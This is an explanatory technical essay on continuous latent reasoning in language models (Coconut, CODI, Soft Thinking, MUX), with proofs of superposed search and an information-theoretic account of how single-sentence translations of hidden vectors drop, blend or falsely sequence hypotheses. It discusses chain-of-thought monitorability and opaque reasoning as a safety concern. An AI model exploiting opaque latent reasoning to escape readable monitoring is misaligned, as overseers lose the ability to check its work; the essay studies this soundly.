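# Single-story translations of AI reasoning that may hold several hypotheses at once

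## Continuous thoughts and the question of translating them

In latent reasoning, a language model carries its intermediate work forward as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and writes down only the answer. Most models that reason today write out their intermediate work in words instead. People can't read vectors directly, so researchers have built tools that turn them into lists of words or into sentences. A single vector may hold several candidate steps at once, but a sentence about it usually gives only one. If the vector does hold several, a fluent sentence that names one of them describes a line of reasoning that never took place in that form.

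### From written steps to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it at the model's input. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at each position. An output layer W uses the final hidden state at position t, h_t, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, softmax(W h_t). The model picks one token and uses its embedding as the next input, e_{t+1}.

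A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. On a hard problem, it therefore writes down intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reads them back in. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a maths problem on a scratchpad. A standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can do long serial reasoning only in this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses that fact as the basis for its argument that reading chains of thought can serve as a safety measure.

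The example throughout is a small puzzle from *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026). Rex is a dax. Every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? A written chain of thought for it reads "Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket." After dax, the next step could be either wug or zug. Suppose the model gives wug a probability of 0.6 and zug 0.4 (invented figures). It still has to write one word, and if it writes "wug", the next input does not include zug.

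Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took that choice out. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), skips the vocabulary altogether and sets

e_{t+1} = h_t

so that the final hidden state itself becomes the next input. A vector that the model feeds back in this way is a continuous thought. In GPT-2 small, the model in most of these experiments, it has 768 numbers. One special token opens the latent stretch and another closes it, after which the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. Hao and colleagues fix the number of thoughts in advance.

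An ordinary model has not been trained to take its own hidden state as an input, so the training goes in stages. On the Rex puzzle, the model would first learn to write all three sentences. In the next stage, a vector would replace "Rex is a dax", and the model would write the other two. Then two vectors would replace the first two sentences, leaving the model to write "Every wug is a blicket". In the last stage, three vectors would replace all three sentences, and the model would write only the answer. Stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c vectors, where c is 1 for the logic puzzles and 2 for arithmetic. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on the all-vector format from the start, accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 34.1% to 14.4%.

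Training counts errors only in the text that remains. As Hao and colleagues point out, this means a vector has to help predict what comes afterwards but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. The vector that replaced "Every dax is a wug" might hold that step, or wug and zug together, or the answer already, or something with no neat English equivalent. So a translator of continuous thoughts has no reference translation to learn from or be checked against. The training problems do come with a gold trace, the reference sequence of correct steps, but that trace describes a correct solution and may or may not describe what the vector holds.

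*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the stages and used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's internal states. Here the same model is both teacher and student. As teacher, it writes out the chain of thought and then the answer; as student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training penalises any difference, at each layer, between the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:". The student therefore learns to reach the state that the written reasoning produces, but need not follow the same steps. The last written step is deleted from the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it and its hidden state would carry little of the reasoning. A small two-layer network adjusts each continuous thought before it goes back into the model. With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on the arithmetic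 test, against 44.1% for the same model trained to write its steps.

Soft Thinking, from Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, needs no training and stays closer to words. The model computes its probabilities p over the vocabulary as usual, and then takes as its next input the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

e_{t+1} = Σ_k p[k] e(k)

where e(k) is the embedding of token k. For Rex that would be 0.6 times the embedding of "wug" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "zug". Zhang and colleagues argue that feeding in the average approximates averaging over all the chains the model could have written. The argument treats the model's output as linear in that input, which a transformer's output is not, so the quality of the approximation is something to measure.

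Soft Thinking feeds the model a mixture of candidate tokens whenever its next-token prediction is uncertain, though later layers may still discard all but one candidate. In Coconut and CODI, the presence of a mixture is itself a conjecture, and any mixture would be a result of training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the first kind of superposition "forced" and the second "learned".

### The test problems

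Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to favor models that keep several options under consideration. Each problem lists "every X is a Y" statements in made-up words that form a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. On average, a problem has 23 points and 36 arrows, and the shortest route to the answer takes 3.8 steps. The question names an individual and two concepts, only one of which can be reached from that individual by following the arrows. The Rex puzzle is a simplified ProsQA problem with only one wrong turn.

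Coconut answered 97.0% of ProsQA questions correctly, against 77.5% for written chain of thought, both with GPT-2. Hao and colleagues took this, along with probes of the vectors, as a sign of breadth-first search, which advances along every open branch one step at a time instead of following one branch to its end. Later theoretical work proved that a transformer can in principle search this way. But the accuracy is weak evidence that Coconut does, because a model in the same experiments scored 95.5% after staged training that removed the written steps without putting vectors in their place. That model must have found a way to the answer that needs no continuous thoughts, and Coconut could be using the same shortcut.

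The other common test bed, GSM8k-Aug, consists of arithmetic word problems. Its makers prompted GPT-4 to expand the training set of GSM8k, a collection of grade-school problems, to about 385,000 examples, and reduced the solutions to equations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. On these problems GPT-2 scored 16.5% when Hao and colleagues trained it to answer immediately, 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with written steps. There is better evidence here than on ProsQA that the vectors help the model reach its answers. But the problems offer less to search through, since Carmen's two multiplications can come in either order and the solution needs both.

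### Competing candidates and compatible facts

"Superposition" has two meanings in this literature. Interpretability researchers have long used it for features, where one vector holds many properties that are all true together. For example, the hidden state at the word "Rex" might record that the word is a name, that it is the subject of the question, and that Rex is a dax. A translator could join these with "and" and lose nothing. The second meaning is a superposition of hypotheses, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define as a hidden state that "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". These candidates compete, so a faithful translation needs to join them with "or" and indicate how much weight each one has.

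The two can be hard to tell apart, as the Rex puzzle shows. Rex is both a wug and a zug, so the two statements are compatible, and they compete only as the next step of a proof that has to end at blicket. Similarly, a vector that contains both 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem may simply hold two correct subtotals. Finding two words in a vector is therefore not enough to establish that the model is holding two hypotheses. That would also take evidence that the model treats them as alternatives, for instance if zug fades from the vector as the model settles on wug, or if the model continues differently after someone pushes the vector towards zug.

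### Word lists and translators

The easiest way to look inside a continuous thought is vocabulary projection, which passes the vector h through the model's own output layer, softmax(W h), as if the model were about to write a word. Coconut does not use the resulting distribution while generating continuous thoughts, but anyone with access to the model can compute it. The same operation on vectors from earlier layers is called the logit lens.

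Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for Carmen's puzzles, using a GPT-2 that they had trained as a Coconut model. The model got the answer right. The top token for an early vector was "30", followed by "-20" and "20", with "300" in tenth place. The top token was "40" for a later vector and "70" for the last. For Rex, we would hope to see a list with "wug" and "zug" at the top, along with their probabilities.

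Such a list is already a crude distributional readout, which gives several hypotheses and a weight for each. But it can show only what corresponds to a single token, and a made-up word like "blicket" may take several. The probabilities are scores for the next token, which need not equal the weight the model gives to a line of reasoning. The method is best justified in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that the projection there amounts to measuring the thought's similarity to each word's embedding. Many larger models use separate matrices.

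A translator is a trained model that describes a hidden state in natural language. The best-known examples are Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one part of the autoencoder writes a description of a hidden state and another part rebuilds the hidden state from that description. Such descriptions are much easier to use than ten tokens and their scores, and they can express things that no single token does.

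Suppose a translator receives the vector one step on from dax and writes, "Rex is a dax, so a wug, so a blicket." Every clause is true and the proof is valid, but if the vector held wug at 0.6 and zug at 0.4, the sentence describes the vector poorly. It omits zug and presents the step to wug as settled when it was not yet settled. This is a single-story readout, which gives one line of reasoning and no alternatives.

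Whether the vector holds alternatives and whether the text reports them are separate questions that need separate evidence. If the vector had held only wug, the sentence about Rex would read exactly the same and would be accurate. A translator could also mention zug after the vector had stopped encoding it, which would be confabulation, a fluent claim that nothing in the source supports. A test that uses only vectors with one remaining candidate will make a translator that always gives a single story look more accurate than it is. If the model took a shortcut, with "blicket" present from the start and the later vectors only preserving it, then the wug story and the more careful story with both branches are equally wrong about what happened.

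### The models in question

Nearly all the direct evidence on continuous thoughts comes from small models. The usual first choice is GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the second is Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) train four latent methods on these two models in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses models as large as a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Soft Thinking is the exception. It requires no training, so testing it on a large model takes relatively little compute, and Zhang and colleagues ran it on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

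Coconut has not scaled easily. Hao and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where it raised arithmetic accuracy only from 42.2% to 43.6% compared with answering immediately. They suspect that heavy training on language makes the switch to vectors harder. Zhang and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, which is that models above roughly 7 billion parameters usually have separate input and output matrices, so hidden states and input embeddings occupy different spaces and hidden states work poorly as inputs.

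As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any deployed frontier model feeds its final hidden state back in place of written reasoning. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, *The Information* cited an anonymous source who said that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) still used the word "reportedly". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the looping.

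In any case, this kind of looping differs from Coconut. A looped transformer sends a token's hidden state through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, which gives it the depth of an ordinary eight-layer model, and then writes a token as any other model would. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, who thinks the report about Astra is probably right, stresses that Astra still produces a written chain of thought. He also describes a one-billion-parameter research model from August 2026 that comes closer to Coconut because it blends the previous position's final hidden state with the embedding of the token it has just written, so both the text and the vector are passed forward.

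Frontier models may nonetheless be starting to need the written steps less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Outsiders have little way to check how far this has gone, because the leading companies do not publish their full architectures. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much latent reasoning a model's design allows, and accompanies a proposal that the companies should disclose this.

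## Proofs that one vector can hold many search paths

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped invent Coconut, proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer can search several branches of a puzzle inside one vector. They wrote down the parameters of a two-layer transformer that does this, which shows that such a search is possible but not that trained models do it.

### A two-layer transformer that searches in parallel

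The task, as in ProsQA, is to tell which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a starting node. The prompt gives each arrow of the graph as three tokens: its source, its target and an end marker. Every node has its own token, and the embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the model can add embeddings and still test for any one of them. For example, the inner product of the sum with the embedding of "wug" is positive if wug is in the sum and zero if it isn't.

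Let V_c be the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most c steps, and u_v the embedding of node v. In the construction, the c-th continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ_{v ∈ V_c} u_v

which is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reached so far, rescaled to length 1. For the Rex puzzle, that gives:

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rex | 1.00 |
| 1 | Rex, dax | 0.71 |
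| 2 | Rex, dax, wug, zug | 0.50 |
| 3 | Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket | 0.45 |

The first layer's attention heads only copy each arrow's source and target into separate parts of the vector at the arrow's end marker. The second layer then takes the inner product of the current thought with the source of every arrow. This is positive for each arrow that starts at a node in the sum, so the thought attends to all of those arrows at once and adds their targets to itself. At thought 2, the arrow from wug to blicket matches along with the three older arrows, and the model adds blicket to the sum without ever choosing between wug and zug.

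This addition leaves the nodes with unequal weights, plus faint traces of unrelated nodes, because softmax attention never gives anything a weight of exactly zero. A small network after the attention step sets every weight below a threshold to zero and all the others to the same value, and a normalisation step then restores the vector's length to 1. When the thoughts are finished, an answer token copies the last thought and boosts both candidates. Blicket scores higher because it has both the boost and its weight in the thought, while gorple has only the boost.

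One fixed set of parameters does this for every graph up to a size limit, provided the model has at least D thoughts. D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from any node to another it can reach. For Rex, three thoughts are enough.

After the clean-up, the vector in this proof holds several candidates but no useful weights for anyone who wants to read it. A word list made from thought 2 would show wug, zug, Rex and dax all tied. The threshold would erase anything the model might have computed about which branch looked more promising.

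### The comparison with written reasoning

Zhu and colleagues compare their D steps with the best known result for written chain of thought in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, which takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. That figure is an upper bound, so fewer written steps might be enough. Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work, but some later papers cite n² as if written reasoning needed that many steps.

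Other results have since filled part of the gap. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that the written reasoning of an idealised transformer, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the problem. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used an abstract model that limits how much information can flow into each token. They proved that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of arrows, and found roughly linear growth when they gave such problems to GPT-5.2. Continuous thoughts therefore seem to have a real advantage, but the proven advantage is smaller than D against n² and rests on idealised models of written reasoning.

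Written search also leaves a readable record of the branches the model abandoned, which the vector version doesn't. In depth-first search, the model follows one branch until it succeeds or gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. For Rex, the text might run "Rex, dax, zug, dax, wug, blicket", which shows that the model tried zug first and gave up on it. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search and learn it by gradient training.

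Written reasoning also has the advantage on some problems. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, point out that a model draws its written tokens at random from a distribution, so it can run randomised algorithms. For example, to estimate how many settings of some yes-or-no variables satisfy a formula, a model reasoning in writing can try random settings, check each one and average the results. The latent reasoning they study has no random draws between output tokens. They proved that written reasoning can approximate some counting problems, and some distributions over solutions, in a polynomial number of steps when latent reasoning can't. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that some of these counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one.

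Xu and Sato's result favours latent reasoning on problems that break into parallel parts. In experiments on graphs with 32 nodes, a looped transformer decided connectivity with 99.0% accuracy after 6 loops, while written reasoning got 88.2% with 32 steps and needed 64 to reach 100%. When the task was to sample valid graph colourings evenly, the looped model concentrated its probability on a small subset, while written reasoning spread it more evenly. Xu and Sato used looped transformers because they found Coconut harder to train, although their theorems cover both. The counting result is a reason for caution in translation, because even a model that can hold many candidates in one vector may be unable to work out how much weight each deserves.

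### Why training may leave several candidates in play

A construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but gradient training might never find them. Coconut's training also seems to discourage the model from keeping several paths, since each problem comes with only one correct path. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a model trained this way would keep other candidates.

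Their explanation centres on one number, μ, which they call the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a thought that contains a node attends to the arrows leaving that node. If the current thought gives node u the weight λ_u, then in their simplified model the next thought gives node v the weight

β_v = λ_v + μ Σ λ_u

where the sum runs over the reached nodes u that have an arrow to v, and λ_v is zero if v is new. At μ = 0, the model ignores the arrows and finds nothing new. A very large μ causes a different problem. Each incoming arrow adds to a node's weight, so after the softmax nearly all the probability goes to whichever node has the most arrows pointing at it, and that node need not be on the correct path.

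During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

where d* is the number of arrows from reached nodes into the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As μ rises, F(μ) climbs towards the largest arrow count in the graph. If some wrong node has more incoming arrows than the correct one, F(μ) meets d* at a finite μ and the growth stops.

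The effect appears in a small extension of the Rex puzzle, in which Rex is also a fep and every fep is a zug. The first thought now holds Rex, dax and fep equally. Two arrows lead from these to zug and one to wug, and the correct next step is still wug. For these counts, the formula implies that training on this step alone would stop at μ ≈ 1.15. The model would give zug a probability of 23%, dax and fep 21% each, wug 12%, Rex 11%, and the two unreached nodes 6% each. At μ = 10, zug would be about 320 times as probable as wug.

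The correct step is far from the top of this list, and a single-story readout that named the strongest new candidate would describe the dead end. The percentages also reflect how many arrows lead to a node, so they shouldn't be read as the model's confidence that the node is on the right path. The 320-to-1 ratio appears only after the softmax. In the vector itself, zug has exactly twice the weight of wug whatever μ is, so a lopsided word list can come from a vector that still holds both.

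The bound on μ holds only under certain conditions. If the correct node has the most incoming arrows, or ties for the most, μ grows without limit. It also grows without limit under a different training loss that rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, which is surprising because that loss seems to encourage breadth. The proof assumes attention without a softmax, a first layer that already copies correctly, and earlier thoughts that are already even mixtures. To check the prediction, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer model and tracked the difference in attention scores between arrows leaving the newest nodes and all other arrows. The difference levelled off near 60 under Coconut's loss and kept rising under a version of the other loss. This supports the claim that μ stays bounded, but it doesn't measure how evenly the model divides its attention among the newest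 arrows.

The training signal also matters. In *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, Gu and Fu (2026) analysed a related network and compared its final vector with the ideal even mixture. The cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match) was 0.69 when training corrected every intermediate vector, but 0.37 when it corrected only the last one. They proved that in the latter case the signal fades before it can shape the earlier steps. Coconut's staged training is closer to correcting every vector and CODI's distillation is closer to correcting only the last, though Gu and Fu tested neither.

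### How many items fit

For all token embeddings to be at right angles to each other, there must be at least as many dimensions as tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the exact construction can't fit in it. The construction could still work approximately, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other.

The inner product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. If we add k such vectors and rescale the sum to length 1, its inner product with each of those k vectors is about 1/√k. Its inner product with any other random vector is noise of about 1/√d. For d = 768, the inner product with each member is 0.32 when k = 10, about nine times the noise, and 0.10 when k = 100, less than three times the noise. When k = 729, it is 0.037, about the same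 size as the noise.

The practical limit is lower, because a reader has to pick the members out of the whole vocabulary. Among 50,000 random vectors, the highest reading from a vector not in the sum would be about 0.15, roughly the same as for a typical member of a 40-item sum. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) tested sums against a vocabulary only twice as large as the number of items in the sum. Its conservative limits were 25 items for 256 dimensions, 50 for 512 and 100 for 1,024, which suggests a limit of around 75 for 768 dimensions.

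An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes. Even if a thought held all of them, each would have a reading of 0.21, about six times the noise, so capacity is not an obstacle on these puzzles, though it could be on larger problems. Learned embeddings are also not random, and tokens with related meanings often have similar vectors, which makes them harder to tell apart in a sum.

### A set of nodes is not a set of paths

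Zhu and colleagues describe a continuous thought as "a superposition of multiple valid search traces", and a survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), similarly refers to "superpositions of multiple reasoning paths". Both descriptions overstate the formula for t_c, which is a sum over nodes and doesn't record which node led to which.

Suppose in a second version of the puzzle every zug is a blicket and wugs lead nowhere, so the correct path runs through zug. The sets of nodes reached after one, two and three steps are unchanged, so all the continuous thoughts are identical in the two puzzles. A translator that saw only these vectors could not determine whether to write "so a wug, so a blicket" or "so a zug, so a blicket".

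Earlier thoughts help somewhat, because they show when each node joined: dax first, then wug and zug together, then blicket. To find a path, the translator also needs the arrows in the prompt. It can start from blicket, look for an arrow leading to it from a node that joined one step earlier, and find wug. The resulting path would be valid, but the translator would have worked it out itself, since the model never singled it out. If both wug and zug led to blicket, there would be no fact about which route the model took. A translator that narrates a path without tracing the arrows has to invent it.

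The number of paths through a graph can grow much faster than the number of nodes. In a graph with ten layers of two nodes each, where every node has arrows to both nodes in the next layer, a thought needs to hold only the start and 20 other nodes, but there are 2^10, or 1,024, paths through the layers. Other encodings can keep more information than a set of nodes does, and *MUX* (2026) proves that one of them loses no information about the tokens it combines.

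However, "Rex is a dax, a wug, a zug and a blicket" would be an accurate translation of thought 3 in the original puzzle. All four statements are true together, and this model never has to choose between wug and zug as its next step. In this construction, a translation can therefore join the vector's contents with "and", while a single-story readout would be wrong to link them with "so", as if they were steps in one chain of reasoning.

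### From possible to actual

None of these proofs can show that a trained model uses the construction. Gu and Fu call the original result a statement of existence, not of learnability. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can compute with the performance of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard matched that performance much better than predictions that a task is easy. The "easy" predictions tend to come from handcrafted constructions, which training may never find.

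The training analyses narrow this gap only for small, simplified networks. Zhu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in two-layer models that they trained from scratch, with one token for each node. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 starts with twelve layers already trained on ordinary text, and it represents many of the made-up names with several tokens. It may also be using the shortcut that needs no continuous thoughts.

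## How much a single sentence loses

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a translator's sentence about a vector leaves out, assuming the vector holds several hypotheses with definite weights.

### The cost in bits

Suppose every dax is now a wug, a zug, a tov and a mip, and the vector after dax gives these four next steps the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of these weights, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures how uncertain the next step is. Here it is 1.85 bits, a little less than the 2 bits for four equally weighted options.

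The translator writes, "Rex is a dax, so a wug." A reader who takes this at face value might be 97% sure of wug and leave 1% for each of the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the reader's weights q are from the true weights p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

The loss is zero when the two lists match, and it grows quickly when the reader gives almost no weight to something that should get a lot. For this reader it is 2.16 bits. If the reader had ruled out the other three steps completely, it would be infinite.

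The loss therefore depends on how the reader interprets the sentence. The table assumes a reader who already knows the names of the four candidates.

| What the reader believes | Weights (wug, zug, tov, mip) | Bits from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly wug | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.16 |
| Probably wug | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.35 |
| No idea which | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.15 |
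| Wug at 40%, no idea about the rest | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.08 |

A reader who believed the sentence is further from the truth than one who has no idea which step comes next. Most of the error comes from false confidence, which a translator could avoid by adding "at about 40%" to the sentence.

Giving all four weights takes little more information. There are 286 ways to split 1 into four weights in steps of a tenth, so picking one takes just over 8 bits. Rounding to tenths hardly matters; for example, if the true weights were 0.43, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.10, the rounded weights would diverge from them by only 0.003 bits.

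*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a study of the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits. In principle, half a token is therefore enough for the four weights. Ordinary English is far less efficient. In that study, notes with one line per item took about twenty tokens per item, roughly a hundred times the theoretical minimum. Even at that rate, four hypotheses would need only eighty tokens, or a short paragraph.

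### When a list gets too long

With three branches at each of six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 paths. If they are equally likely, each has a weight of about 0.0014, which rounds to 0.0 at one decimal place, and a list of ten paths covers only 1.4% of the total weight. A full list at twenty tokens per path would take almost 15,000 tokens. If a reader were 97% sure of one path and spread the other 3% evenly over the rest, the KL divergence of the reader's beliefs from the true distribution would be about 5 bits.

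A sentence can't list all 729 paths, but a shorter description may still work. If the choice at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, six lists of three weights describe every path, which takes about 36 bits with weights rounded to the nearest tenth. If all the branches are equally likely, "any branch at any step, all equally likely" is shorter still. But if every choice depends on the earlier ones, each of the 364 branching points needs its own weights. At the same precision, that takes about 2,200 bits, which would be many pages in English.

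Given the capacity limits described earlier, one GPT-2 vector could hardly hold the 729 paths separately. If a vector does cover that many paths, it probably holds them in a compressed form, such as a set of nodes, and a text could use the same compression.

### Dropping, blending and false sequence

The sentence about wug drops candidates. It names one and leaves out the rest, and what it does name was really in the vector.

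A translator can also blend the candidates into something that matches none of them. If a vector were halfway between "the first subtotal is 30" and "the first subtotal is 40", a translator might write 35. Vectors like this exist by design in the training method of Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*. They collect several correct written solutions to the same problem and compress each into a sequence of vectors, z. They then create additional training targets by mixing pairs of solutions:

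z = λ z^(j) + (1 − λ) z^(k)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 the fair translation is "half solution j, half solution k". A translator that had only ever seen vectors for single solutions would have to find one solution that fits the midpoint, and there may not be one.

The remaining error is false sequence, in which the translator presents simultaneous alternatives as successive steps: "Rex is a dax, so a wug, so a zug." The sentence names every alternative correctly, but the model never went from wug to zug. This error is hard to catch because the sentence looks like ordinary reasoning and seems more complete than one that drops zug.

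A weighted word list avoids blending, and it avoids dropping for the words it includes. It doesn't avoid false sequence, because a list like "wug 0.4, zug 0.3" gives a weight for each word but doesn't show how the words are related, so the reader has to supply "or", "and" or "then". Readers could infer the relation from the weights only if weights always meant probabilities, and in several recent methods they don't.

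### One calculation or three rival answers

The clearest case is *MUX*, a training method from July 2026. It divides a written solution into steps and trains each continuous thought towards a weighted sum of the tokens in one step. For a step with tokens r_1 to r_S, the target is

mux(r) = Σ_j α_j onehot(r_j), with α_j = w_j / Σ_l w_l

where onehot(r_j) is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token r_j and 0 for every other token. Training pushes the thought's vocabulary projection towards this target. The default weights are w_j = 0.9^(j−1), so each token gets 90% of the weight of the one before it.

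The last step of Carmen's problem is 30 + 40 = 70. If we leave out the signs for brevity, the target is 37% for "30", 33% for "40" and 30% for "70". A model uncertain between three rival answers could produce the same list. The entropy is 1.58 bits in both cases, although nothing in Carmen's calculation is uncertain.

Someone who knows the code can recover the step exactly, because the weights give the order. Repeated tokens make this harder, because the sum records only each token's total weight. With weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, for example, "30 40 40" and "40 30 30" produce the same sum, because each number has a total weight of 3 in both sequences. *MUX* proves that the sum is exactly invertible if and only if no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. In symbols, Σ c_j α_j must be nonzero whenever every c_j is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one isn't 0. Any rational decay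 rate between 0 and 1 meets this condition, whatever the length of the step. At a rate of 0.9, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough for every step in the experiments, the longest of which had 11 tokens.

The same formula can represent a search frontier. If the tokens are the nodes that a search has just reached, their order doesn't matter and each gets an equal weight. *MUX* proves that a sequence of vectors can carry such a frontier, together with the nodes already visited, through a whole breadth-first search. Like the earlier constructions, this proof shows only that suitable vectors exist, but *MUX* also reports a measurement from trained models. The task was to put a plus or minus sign in front of each integer in a list to get the smallest non-negative total. On average, the top five tokens for each thought included 90% of the partial sums reachable at that point, compared with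 14% for Coconut.

To tell whether "30, 40, 70" is one calculation or three rival answers, the reader must know which code the model uses. The proof of exact recovery assumes this knowledge, since it requires the length of each step and the weights as well as the sums. In principle the 0.9 pattern could reveal the code, but trained thoughts match their targets only roughly. On arithmetic, the top five tokens included 69% of the tokens in the step.

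Readers can often guess the order from the content, since 30 + 40 = 70 makes sense and 70 + 30 = 40 doesn't. When *MUX* replaced the decaying weights with equal ones, which erase the order, a one-billion-parameter Llama still scored 54.2% on arithmetic, compared with 57.2% with decaying weights. A small network could also recover some of the steps from the equally weighted sums. But a network trained to output steps will do so even when the tokens are competing hypotheses, falsely presenting them as a sequence.

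Other methods show that the form of the vector reveals little about whether its tokens are alternatives. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) also combines several tokens into one vector, but it draws them independently for the same position, so they are alternatives. In *A\*-Thought-V2*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models of up to 27 billion parameters, using the plain average of all the tokens in a step as the target. Entropy is higher at these positions than in ordinary text, which they attribute mainly to the broad targets. Twenty different tokens averaged equally would give a target with an entropy of 4.3 bits, even if the step contained no rival hypotheses.

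The ambiguity has already affected how researchers interpret their results. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, asked whether their model's thoughts compress a single solution or hold several, and found evidence for both in the same vocabulary weights. For compression, they counted how many tokens of the reference solution appeared among the top tokens for each thought. The average was above one for almost every problem. To look for several solutions, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions and scored each by the weight its tokens received, averaging the logarithms over the steps. They turned the scores into probabilities P_m and computed an effective number of solutions,

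N_eff = exp(−Σ P_m ln P_m)

which is 1 if a single solution gets all the probability. The averages were between 3 and 4, well above their threshold of 1.7, and they concluded that the thoughts hold several solutions at once.

A high N_eff doesn't show that the thoughts hold several solutions, because solutions to the same problem share many tokens. Suppose the thoughts hold only the reference solution, and three alternatives each contain tokens that account for 60% of the weight at every step. The formula then gives the reference solution a probability of 0.36 and each alternative 0.21, and N_eff is 3.9. Deng and colleagues allowed for some overlap when they set their threshold, but they kept any alternative that was less than 90% similar to the others. Their measurement fits either several solutions in superposition or one solution whose numbers appear in the others.

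### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a translation should "report the distribution", they could mean any of the following:

- the weights of the hypotheses inside the vector
- the answers the model would give if someone sampled it many times
- the activations that would fit a given text.

Sampled answers don't reliably show how a vector weights its hypotheses. If a vector holds wug and zug equally and both lead to blicket, the model will answer "blicket" every time. Answers can also vary when the vectors don't. Kim and colleagues kept each problem's continuous thoughts fixed and sampled 512 answers per problem from GPT-2 models on grade-school arithmetic. With CODI, a single answer was right 37.9% of the time, and at least one of the 512 was right for 76.3% of the problems. This variation came from writing out the answer, so it doesn't show that the thoughts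 held several hypotheses. When any model's sampled answers disagree, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* treats it as an open question whether the hypotheses competed throughout or each run committed early to one of them.

Some of the variation may lie between sets of thoughts rather than in any single vector, and even a perfect translation of one set would miss it. Kim and colleagues' method draws a new set of thoughts for each answer. Given 512 answers per problem, it got at least one right on 43.4% of a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 30.7% for CODI, although its single answers were slightly worse.

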